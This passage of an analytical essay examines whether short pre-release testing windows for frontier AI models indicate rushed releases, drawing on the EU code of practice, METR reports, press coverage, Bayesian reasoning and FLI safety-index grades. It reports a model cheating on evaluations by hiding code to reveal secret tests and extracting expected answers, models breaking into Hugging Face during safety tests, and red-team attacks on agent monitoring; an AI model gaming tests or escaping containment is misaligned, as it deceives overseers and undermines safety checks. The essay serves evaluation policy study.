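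- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Neither exception shortens the time for a participating evaluator. But the 20 days are an example of what is appropriate, so a signatory could argue that a familiar test needs fewer. A week is easier to defend for rerunning an established benchmark than for a new kind of experiment.

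The code's legal force is limited. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary, but says it sets a minimum standard and may influence what people expect of developers worldwide. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can also show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

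A window shorter than 20 business days does not automatically breach EU law. If the developer signed the code, a rater can fairly ask why it considered less time appropriate. If it did not sign, 20 business days is still a useful benchmark, but the developer broke no promise by allowing less time.

### AEF-1 and the three access levels

Another standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, is voluntary for developers. Charnock and colleagues quote it as setting "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators receive relevant information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities. These provisions concern access and information, while the 20-day figure Charnock and colleagues use comes from the EU code.

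Neither document specifies which kind of access an evaluator needs in each case. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap with three access levels. They surveyed published evaluation reports and existing standards to see what developers already provide, then looked at research on open-weight models to see what else is possible. They used earlier literature and expert discussions to sort the results.

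At the middle level, evaluators get grey-box access, which lets them retrain the model on their own data and see some of its internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time before release | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
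| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" in the code. They acknowledge that they worked from public information, so developers may give evaluators more than public sources show. They also acknowledge that people can reasonably interpret the code differently.

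The levels hardly differ in how much time they give evaluators. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. Even the lowest level would therefore give many evaluators more time than they get now.

The paper is also inconsistent about what 20 business days would achieve. It presents the figure as enough time to design, adapt and debug tests properly, but its description of AL1, which has the same minimum, says that evaluators would have too little time to rerun tests or design their own. Twenty business days is a reasonable minimum to ask for, but the paper does not show that it is enough.

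Its advice on trade-offs is more useful for judging a particular case. A very short window reduces the value of extra information, because evaluators have no time to use it. But a developer that cannot offer more time could partly compensate with deeper access. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator that sees only the answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, the evaluator could read off the 1-in-1,000 rate.

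Deeper access does not fully make up for a short window, though, because tools for examining a model's internal workings take time to use. But some flaws, such as a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, are very hard to find from outputs alone, even with plenty of time. A rater comparing two windows of equal length therefore needs to know what the evaluators could do during them.

### When access is good and the result is still unclear

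Some problems in an evaluation have little to do with the length of the testing window. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had unusually broad access but could not produce a reliable time horizon, the measure that rates tasks by how long they take a person.

Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count such attempts:

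| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting the attempts in which Sol cheated as failures may underestimate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had not found a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out discards so much data that the interval becomes too wide to be useful. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Running the same tasks again would mostly have produced more cheating.

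A longer window might still have let METR close the loopholes it found, reword the tasks and test again. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. However, a capable model may find new loopholes in the revised tasks.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It relied less on its own measurement than on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A rater who knew only how many weeks METR had with Sol would therefore have had a poor guide to the strength of the result.

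### Risks that a longer window does not cover

Even an excellent test just before release comes too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares such tests with crash tests for cars and safety tests for toys, which work well because the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own during training or internal use.

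METR considers testing before release probably necessary, since it can prevent a lot of harm by outside users, but insufficient on its own. It recommends that developers at least test for dangerous abilities before they use a model widely inside the company. It also recommends that they forecast what future models will be able to do, protect models against theft, monitor internal use and be more open about how they make decisions.

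In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety tests before their release, Axios reported. A longer testing window would not have addressed this risk, and more days in a poorly isolated environment would give a model more chances to get out.

Internal use before release makes it harder to rate developers by their testing windows. Suppose one developer gives an evaluator five weeks before release, but its staff have already used the model for three months. Another gives only two weeks before release, but it let the evaluator test an earlier version before staff began using it. The second developer may have managed the risks of internal use better, despite its shorter window.

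Some of METR's recent work does not involve testing a model for release. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of the safety organisation Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR's broader proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, also covers a developer's internal incidents, how much AI is speeding up its research, and whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected. However long evaluators had with the model, they would need access to the company's systems and records to answer those questions.

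## When does a short window show that a release was rushed?

People who cite a short testing window may mean that the window was short, that it was shorter than for earlier models, that it was shorter than the developer had promised or a rule required, or that the developer released the model knowing that testing was incomplete. Only the last is a claim that the release was rushed, since a careful developer can give an evaluator only a few days and a release can be rushed even after a long window.

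METR said it evaluated o3 in a "relatively short time", and its evaluation shows that evidence about one model can support some of the four claims better than others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | The public evidence on METR and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The window was short | Dates, and the work that the evaluator could not fit in | Three weeks or 15 days; METR used only simple scaffolds |
| It was shorter than before | Figures from the same evaluator, counted the same way, for comparable models | METR reportedly had less time with o1-preview and GPT-4.5 |
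| It was shorter than promised or required | A written commitment or rule that already applied | The EU's 20-business-day example came later |
| The developer knew that testing was incomplete | A record of what the people who approved the release had been told | METR did not write that it had warned OpenAI |

Even with good figures, a comparison with earlier models can mislead. The blogger miclchen collected published testing times with an AI model's help and spot-checked the results for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. According to this list, the UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 early the next year. The eight days began on a Thursday and included six working days, so the institute's time fell by half. But its American counterpart, CAISI, had a one-week window for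 both models, so a rater's conclusion about whether Anthropic had cut testing time would depend on which evaluator's figures the rater used.

### The Financial Times report

The best-known charge of haste appeared on 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

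A person familiar with the testing of o3 explained the short window by saying that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and that growing demand now made the company want models out faster. The person called this "a recipe for disaster", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

The Financial Times also reported a complaint about the content of the tests. OpenAI had earlier committed to specialised tests of whether its models could be misused, for example to help someone make a biological weapon. These tests can involve fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected data to see how dangerous it could become. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for these tests.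 OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o that could solve a particular biological task, but included no such result for newer models. Outsiders can check this complaint more easily than the one about time, because they can look for the results in the safety reports.

OpenAI replied that it had automated some tests, so it could spend less time on them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard required fine-tuning, that it followed best practice and documented its methods, and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models.

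In this reply, OpenAI accepted that testing took less time than before but denied that this made the tests worse. Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the reduction, but it saves less time on the slow work of reading failed attempts and designing new experiments.

In its system card for o3, OpenAI did not directly answer METR's remark about time. It wrote that it had shared some of its internal results with METR, along with context to help METR interpret METR's own results. That information may have saved METR some work, but METR still considered the time short.

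### The GPT-4 baseline

The six months and the few days of testing contrasted in the Financial Times report may measure different things. The Decoder wrote that GPT-4 "underwent six months of testing", which could describe a whole programme with many people joining and leaving. Windows Central wrote that testers had up to six months, which sounds more like the longest time any one tester had.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 does not resolve this. In a passage that miclchen quotes, OpenAI said it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the release, but it did not say how long any of them had access. The experts were also there to "qualitatively probe" the model and give feedback, which differs from running a fixed set of tasks and measuring the results.

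GPT-4o's testing lasted either about ten weeks or one week, depending on how it is counted. Outside testers tried successive versions from early March 2024, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the model on 13 May, but OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks took one week. If the six months for GPT-4 are the longer kind of figure and the days for o3 are the shorter kind, part of the apparent drop in testing time comes from the difference in counting.

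METR's reported testing windows have not steadily shrunk since 2024; those for o3 and GPT-5 were longer than the ones before. No comparable figure for GPT-4 is available.

The GPT-4 baseline still has some value. One of the Financial Times' sources said that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A programme of a few days could have missed them. However, GPT-4's testers had few ready-made tests to start from, so a modern team might make the same discoveries much faster. OpenAI's reply and the eight sources together make it likely that testing had become shorter, but they do not show that it had become 20 or 30 times shorter.

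### One week for GPT-4o

The best-documented case of schedule pressure at OpenAI occurred during the testing of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post reported on it in July 2024, relying partly on three anonymous sources. OpenAI had recently adopted its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry through the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun.

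An anonymous representative of the team that ran the tests gave the newspaper a detailed defence. Once he realised that time would be tight, he spoke to the company's leaders in April, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said that the week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

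OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She also said the company had held back some audio and image features to continue its safety work.

Both sides therefore agreed that the window was short but disagreed about whether the testing was incomplete. The party invitation adds little on that point, since it shows only that OpenAI expected to launch something in May, which it would also have done under the fallback plan. The plan counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because bad results could have changed which model customers received. But it offered no protection against a danger that a week of testing was too short to reveal.

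The representative also said that his team warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews test results and advises the leadership, that it would have limited time to analyse the results. OpenAI's leaders may therefore have had complete tests but a hasty review. This is the strongest evidence in the account that the release was rushed. It concerns the time between the findings and the release, which can't be inferred from the length of testing.

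The Post also quoted William Saunders, a former research engineer at OpenAI, who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February, so his remark is evidence about OpenAI's earlier habits, not about the week in question.

No evaluator's remark revealed any of this. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4o's system card that METR and Apollo Research had assessed the model after its text version launched, so neither could have complained about having too little time before the launch. A rater who looked only for such complaints would have found nothing wrong with the release.

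### Innocent explanations

A model that barely improves on its predecessor needs less new testing. This could explain the two-week window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR judged to be an incremental improvement. It is a poor explanation for o3's short window, because METR found that o3 was more capable than other public models. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported finding no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. But OpenAI needed tests to establish that, so the result cannot explain why it planned for a short window. OpenAI also called GPT-4.5 its largest and most knowledgeable model yet in the card. A forecast made before testing began would be better evidence that the developer expected a modest upgrade.

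Training can also overrun, so the final checkpoint arrives late and evaluators have only the time left before launch. This explains why the window was short, but not why the developer kept the launch date. The delay is a good excuse only if the final version is so similar to earlier ones that their test results still apply. OpenAI makes this claim about its checkpoints, and could support it by running a sample of the same tests on both versions and publishing the differences in results.

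Sometimes a developer's staff test a model for months while an outside evaluator gets a week. The evaluator's remark then reveals little about the testing as a whole. But the Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI's staff also had only days to test o3, and OpenAI's own representative said that the internal tests of GPT-4o took one week. In other cases, outsiders usually cannot tell how long the internal tests lasted, though developers could settle this by publishing the dates.

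Testing may also have been short because of the evaluator. Miclchen warns that access seven days before a launch does not mean seven days of evaluation, and an evaluator with few staff may be busy with another model for half that time. It would help to know whether the evaluator asked for more time and whether the developer refused.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a difficult case. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and decided against a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in its system card, so it knew at release that one outside assessment was missing. This is stronger evidence of a rushed release than a remark about a short window. But a larger team at Apollo might have finished in time, and other tests may have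 covered the same risks. It is also unclear whether Apollo asked Anthropic to wait.

Evaluators can get more done in a short window if they have had earlier access to a related model. METR's work on GPT-5 probably helped it in this way during its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Earlier access is a weaker explanation for Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra, because Apollo had never seen the reasoning of the model that Astra replaced.

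Finally, a remark about time may be a routine caveat. METR seems to usually report how long its work took. It wrote that most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took "a single week", and that its evaluation of GPT-5 "took place over three weeks". Such a remark is therefore weak evidence of a complaint, though its wording can still be informative. METR wrote that it had done its work on o3 in "only three weeks", but didn't use "only" for the three weeks it spent on GPT-5.

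METR found its three weeks with o3 too short, but in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) it called its GPT-5 evaluation, which lasted about as long, "a big step forward". Something other than the number of days probably made the difference. METR had more information from OpenAI for the GPT-5 evaluation, and having less may be part of the reason it found the o3 period too short.

### How much one remark should change an estimate

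These explanations matter because a remark about a short testing window is evidence of a rushed release only if evaluators make it more often after rushed releases than after careful ones. An example with invented numbers shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on the difference between those two rates.

Suppose that 50 of 200 releases are rushed. Before hearing from any evaluator, a rater would put the chance that a given release was rushed at 25%. Suppose also that evaluators comment on a lack of time after 60% of the rushed releases and 30% of the 150 careful ones. They would then comment on 30 rushed releases and 45 careful ones. Since 30 of those 75 releases were rushed, a comment should raise the rater's estimate from 25% to 40%.

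If evaluators comment after only 10% of the careful releases, they make 15 remarks about those releases instead of 45. Then 30 of the 45 releases with a remark were rushed, or 67%.

The general rule uses odds. A chance of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. The rater multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the remark is after a rushed release as after a careful one:

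odds after the remark = odds before the remark × likelihood ratio

| Chance before the remark | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the remark | Chance after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 25% | 6 | 6 to 3 | 67% |
| 10% | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |

The starting estimate also matters, as the last line shows. A rater who thinks only one release in ten is rushed should still doubt that a particular release was rushed after a remark with a ratio of six.

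Nobody has measured these ratios for real evaluators, so a rater has to judge them from the circumstances. The ratio for METR's remark about o3 is probably nearer to two than to six, because METR often mentions how long it had and did not report asking for more time. The ratio would be much higher if an evaluator wrote that it had told the developer that its tests for cyber attacks were unfinished, because evaluators would seldom have reason to write that after a careful release.

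### Counting the same testers twice

A rater may want to combine METR's remark with the Financial Times report. Suppose the report alone has a likelihood ratio of three and the remark a ratio of two. If the report and the remark are independent, the rater can multiply the ratios to get six, which raises an estimate of 25% to 67%.

Multiplying is wrong if the same people are behind both the remark and the press report. An evaluator who felt short of time might tell a reporter and then write the same thing in a public report. If everyone who writes such a remark also talks to a reporter, the press report adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 40%. If the sources overlap only partly, the estimate should fall between 40% and the figure that multiplying gives.

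For o3, METR's account and the Financial Times' report may share a source. The newspaper's sources described the experience of outside groups as well as staff, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* attributed one quotation to "one current tester". METR was one of a handful of outside organisations that tested o3. There is no public evidence that anyone at METR spoke to the Financial Times, and METR had three weeks, whereas the sources described "just days". This difference makes a shared source less likely, but it also means that the two accounts do not confirm the same fact.

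For a rater who already has METR's remark, the accounts from OpenAI's staff are the most valuable part of the press report, because staff could know how long the internal tests lasted, which METR could not observe. But eight colleagues who discuss the same launch with one another provide less evidence than eight people who formed their views independently.

Repeated coverage of the same investigation adds no evidence. Investing.com, Windows Central, The Decoder, City AM and Chivers's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) all summarised the same Financial Times article. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) drew on the Washington Post's account of GPT-4o. A rater who found all of these articles would have two investigations, one for each model.

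### Evidence that would settle a case

A dated log of access, findings and the decision to release could replace much of this guesswork. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers the access and the draft report, but not who at OpenAI read the draft or when the company decided to go ahead. OpenAI has published part of the missing information for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, by listing which of the outside assessors' recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. A dated list like this, for a model that an evaluator had tested independently, would let outsiders see what the developer knew when it chose to release.

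How a developer responds to a warning is also strong evidence. Suppose an evaluator writes that it needs two more weeks to finish its cyber tests. It is hard to argue that the developer rushed if it then delays the release, but the claim is close to proven if it keeps the date and has no other tests for that risk. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o would have been only a partial defense against this claim, because it covered alarming results but not, in the Post's account, unfinished tests.

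A broken commitment would prove the narrower claim that a window was shorter than promised, but only if the commitment was written and specific, and most have not been specific. More than a dozen companies made voluntary promises to the White House about independent safety testing, but the Post's account mentions no minimum number of days. After GPT-4o, Held said that OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future, again without a figure. Later reports that staff had "just days" seem inconsistent with that promise, but its wording is too vague to show that OpenAI broke it. OpenAI's contracts with its evaluators might be more specific. Their terms are confidential, according to the excerpts that OpenAI has published, so outsiders would not necessarily learn if an evaluator received less time than its contract provided.

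Laws give outsiders a firmer standard to check a release against. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Unlike a complaint that a testing window was "short", an accusation of this kind can lead to a ruling. Until there is a ruling, a rater should record the accusation as disputed.

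### OpenAI's delays in 2026

A rater might wonder whether OpenAI's decision to slow some of its work in the summer of 2026 should change the verdict on its earlier releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The main reasons OpenAI gave were its models' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

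The pause shows that OpenAI will accept an expensive delay in some circumstances. But it delayed training, it followed a serious public incident, and OpenAI did not attribute it to an evaluator's warning about unfinished tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold in every category it tracked, so the company's behaviour in August 2026 is weak evidence of how it weighed the schedule against testing in April 2025.

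The pause is equally weak evidence that a release was rushed. OpenAI did acknowledge that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools, but that gap was in supervision inside the company. It does not show that tests before any particular release were incomplete.

Despite the new caution, Apollo had only three days for its outside evaluation of Astra, which OpenAI released about two weeks after the announcement. The stricter security rules may even have contributed to the short window, since OpenAI kept many Astra training and evaluation jobs on hold until they met the new requirements. OpenAI said it was moving safety work to the new systems first, but did not mention Apollo's tests.

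A developer's later statements about a release are better evidence of whether it was rushed than how the developer handles the next one. OpenAI's representative said that the process for GPT-4o was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team had decided not to repeat it, though he did not concede that the tests were incomplete.

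## How do published ratings use these statements?

The safety index published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has no separate score for evaluators' remarks about testing time. A remark can still influence a grade, but only if FLI's staff include it in the evidence they give to their expert reviewers, or if a reviewer already knows about it. The Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions cover the period when most of the remarks were made.

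### From remark to grade

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers. FLI's staff compile evidence sheets from public documents, press reports and developers' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts then read the sheets and give each developer a letter grade in the areas they know best. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each of six areas, then averages the six results to get an overall grade.

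Testing by evaluators falls under Risk Assessment, which has six indicators. Three cover the developer's own tests for dangerous abilities, its elicitation, and its trials of how much a model helps people do harm. The other three cover independent review of the developer's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities.

For the indicator on outside testing, FLI collects evidence on who the evaluators were, how deep and how long their access was, who paid them, and whether they could publish. FLI sets no weights for the six Risk Assessment indicators, so a reviewer may ignore outside testing or base the whole grade on it. With equal weights, it would make up a sixth of the Risk Assessment grade and about 3% of the overall grade, and testing time would be only part of that.

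The reviewers' scale doesn't mention time either. In the 2026 edition, a C in Risk Assessment means partial assessments with uneven elicitation and little outside input, while a D means fragmented assessments with no outside review. In the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers instead judged how confident they were that a developer would detect dangerous abilities. METR's remark about o3 fits that older scale better, because METR was warning that its scores might be too low. The change of scale also makes it risky to read much into a rise or fall in a developer's grade between the two editions.

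FLI prints a summary of what the EU's code of practice requires for outside evaluators next to the developers' entries. The summary lists adequate time as a requirement but omits the code's example of 20 business days. A reviewer who did not know the code would have had no figure on the sheet to compare with a developer's two or three weeks.

### The survey question on testing time

Most of the durations on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) sheets come from one multiple-choice question. In Summer 2025, FLI asked developers for the longest period for which an outside evaluator had "continuous access" to the model before release. The options were less than one week, or more than one, two, three or five weeks. FLI puts the question to developers, not evaluators, and acknowledges that it cannot verify the answers and has to assume they are truthful.

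The question asks for the longest period any evaluator had, so the answer doesn't show whether others had much less time. OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" in the survey for the 2026 edition, which graded GPT-5.5. SecureBio reportedly had about a week with that model. Both can be true if another evaluator had longer. A developer that gave one evaluator six weeks and five others two days each could truthfully choose the highest option.

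The question about continuous access comes closest to covering the testing window, but the answer doesn't show how long evaluators worked, how long they had the final checkpoint, or how much time passed between their findings and the release.

The options are too broad to check a developer against the EU's example of 20 business days, or four weeks, which falls between two of them. A developer that selected "more than three weeks" might have given an evaluator 16 business days or 25. OpenAI's answer for o3, "more than two weeks", also doesn't resolve the disagreement between OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks, because it is consistent with both.

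### What the three editions recorded

The table shows the developers that reported a duration in at least one edition, with Anthropic and Meta included for comparison. The grades are for Risk Assessment as a whole. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, appears as Z.ai in later editions.

| Edition | Developer and model | Longest access, according to the developer | Evaluators named | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
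| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Over 2 weeks | Yes | C |
| Summer 2025 | Zhipu AI | Over 3 weeks | No | F |
| Summer 2025 | xAI | No outside testing | None to name | F |
| Winter 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Yes | B |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Yes | B |
| Winter 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | No | C+ |
| Winter 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | Over 5 weeks | No | D |
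| Summer 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Yes | C+ |
| Summer 2026 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 to 3 weeks | Yes | C+ |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not given | Yes | C+ |
| Summer 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Not given | Yes | D+ |
| Summer 2026 | xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not given | No | D- |

In the Winter 2025 edition, the developers that reported longer windows received lower grades. Anthropic shared the highest grade in Risk Assessment, although its evaluators had little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic, report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet gives the date the UK AI Security Institute received the model, but no duration.

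The pattern shows that a developer could get a good grade despite a short testing window, and that a long window was not enough to earn one. It does not show that reviewers preferred short windows, because Anthropic and OpenAI also published far more about their own tests than xAI did, and those tests count towards the same grade.

In the second-to-last edition, Google reported a testing window of three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and named no evaluators. In the latest edition, it reported two to three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which gave outsiders more to check. Google's grade was C+ both times, but the models and some of the reviewers were different, so the shorter window and the added disclosure did not necessarily offset each other.

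The Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 sheets on outside testing include no remarks from evaluators about a lack of time. For GPT-5, the sheet gives only the testing duration OpenAI reported, though FLI linked to the part of METR's report that describes METR's access, which a reviewer could have read. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI quoted METR on whether OpenAI's redactions had changed METR's conclusions, not on how long METR had to test.

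### An unverified five weeks and a documented three

A rater who took the Winter 2025 answers at face value would rank xAI first for testing time, Google second and OpenAI third. The fairness of that ranking depends on how much weight to give answers that only the developer can check.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's answer of two to three weeks for GPT-5 because FLI's sheet lists nine outside testers, including METR, which published its own report. METR wrote that it received access four weeks before the release, which suggests that OpenAI's answer was, if anything, too low. OpenAI may have counted only the testing and not the days between METR's interim report and the release.

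Nobody can check xAI's five weeks against an evaluator's account, because xAI didn't name its evaluators and FLI's sheet cites only the survey as its source. A few months earlier, xAI had told FLI that it had commissioned no outside testing for its previous flagship model. xAI could have gone from no outside testing to the longest reported window in one release, but a change that large is a good reason to ask for confirmation. Even if the figure is correct, five weeks could mean a broad evaluation by a skilled team or a narrow test that someone ran occasionally.

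In the Winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) added a recommendation that xAI allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4. This is odd, because xAI had the longest reported testing window. FLI did not explain the recommendation, but the reviewers may have doubted xAI's answer, or they may have meant the range of tests or xAI's own testing.

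Another difficulty is that Zhipu AI's Summer 2025 answer leaves open whether the evaluation had taken place. The company reported more than three weeks of access, but wrote that it "intend[s] to share" its model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name.

Unverified answers arguably deserve some credit. An evaluator may have good reasons for staying anonymous, especially if it works on weapons or for a government. A developer that lies to a rater also risks embarrassment if a former employee or the evaluator contradicts it. If raters ignored every answer they could not confirm, they would favour developers whose evaluators like to publish.

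An unverified long window should not outrank a documented short one. Outsiders can find out what the evaluator did during a documented window and what it failed to finish, which matters more than the number of weeks. A rater could list the longer figure as unconfirmed and leave it out of the ranking. The developer could then easily improve its position by naming one evaluator or allowing one to confirm the dates to FLI in private.

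### Why OpenAI could lead in July 2026

In the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that OpenAI led Risk Assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its varied outside testing. Yet OpenAI is also the developer whose evaluators have most often mentioned a lack of time. The lead was small enough that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+, and FLI did not publish the averages behind those letters.

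Developers score higher on the indicators if they test for many risks and disclose how they did so. Two reviewers praised OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks, and its entry on outside testing is the most detailed. OpenAI listed evaluators for biological, cyber and scheming risks, and reported that they could use versions of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also described its limits on their use of the model and its arrangements for publishing their findings. Anthropic named only one outside evaluator for Opus 4.7, the UK AI Security Institute, and a reviewer criticised Anthropic's "minimal external footprint".

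The timing of the evidence also helped OpenAI. FLI stopped collecting it on 3 June 2026, three months before OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-6 Astra system card that Apollo Research had only three days for testing. For GPT-5.5, the model FLI did grade, there was no METR report that could have included a complaint, because METR had early access but chose not to evaluate the model directly. OpenAI told FLI that METR made this choice because it had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer-term assessment.

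Reviewers criticised OpenAI over the timing of its outside tests, not the length of its testing windows. OpenAI had disclosed that these tests finished only after its staff were using the model widely, and FLI recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before such use begins. FLI also wrote that OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, but its own survey appendix contradicts this. Meta answered there that its outside tests finished before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google did not specify whether theirs did, so reviewers had no comparable disclosure to criticise.

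The reviewers' other comments on outside testing mostly concern independence. FLI expanded its survey for this edition to ask whether each evaluator had financial or governance ties to the developer or depended on it commercially. OpenAI answered that METR and the American and British institutes had none of these ties. For Apollo, SecureBio and the security firm Irregular, it ruled out only governance ties. Google wrote that it checks evaluators' independence and pays them for their work whatever they conclude. For both developers, FLI counted such payments as a limit on the evaluators' independence.

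These answers could help a reviewer interpret a remark about time, or the absence of one, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's money may be less willing to complain. They don't show whether any evaluator held back a complaint.

### Could a remark have changed a grade?

FLI's averaging limits how much a remark could change a company's score. Suppose five reviewers grade OpenAI's Risk Assessment, and one lowers the grade from C+ (2.3 points on FLI's scale) to C (2.0) after reading METR's comment about o3. The average for Risk Assessment would fall by 0.06 points (0.3 divided by five), and the overall score by 0.01 (0.06 divided by six). If all five did the same, the overall score would fall by 0.05.

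Such small changes can still alter the published letter grade. In Winter 2025, OpenAI's overall score was 2.31 and a C+ began at 2.3, so a fall of 0.05 would have lowered its grade to a C. Its Summer 2026 score of 2.28 is just below that cutoff. FLI's table accordingly shows a C, although the text of the same edition gives OpenAI a C+.

There is no way to tell whether any reviewer made such a change, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential and each grade covers six indicators that reviewers can weight as they like. A reviewer in Summer 2025 could have read METR's remark in the press, since METR published it while FLI was collecting evidence. The closest published comment from that edition is one reviewer's complaint that developers invested too little in outside evaluations, which reduced the reviewer's confidence in them. The comment concerns the whole industry and doesn't mention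 time.

FLI could measure the remark's effect by removing it from some reviewers' sheets. But with a panel of six to eight, ordinary disagreement between reviewers would probably hide any effect that wasn't large.

### Other raters

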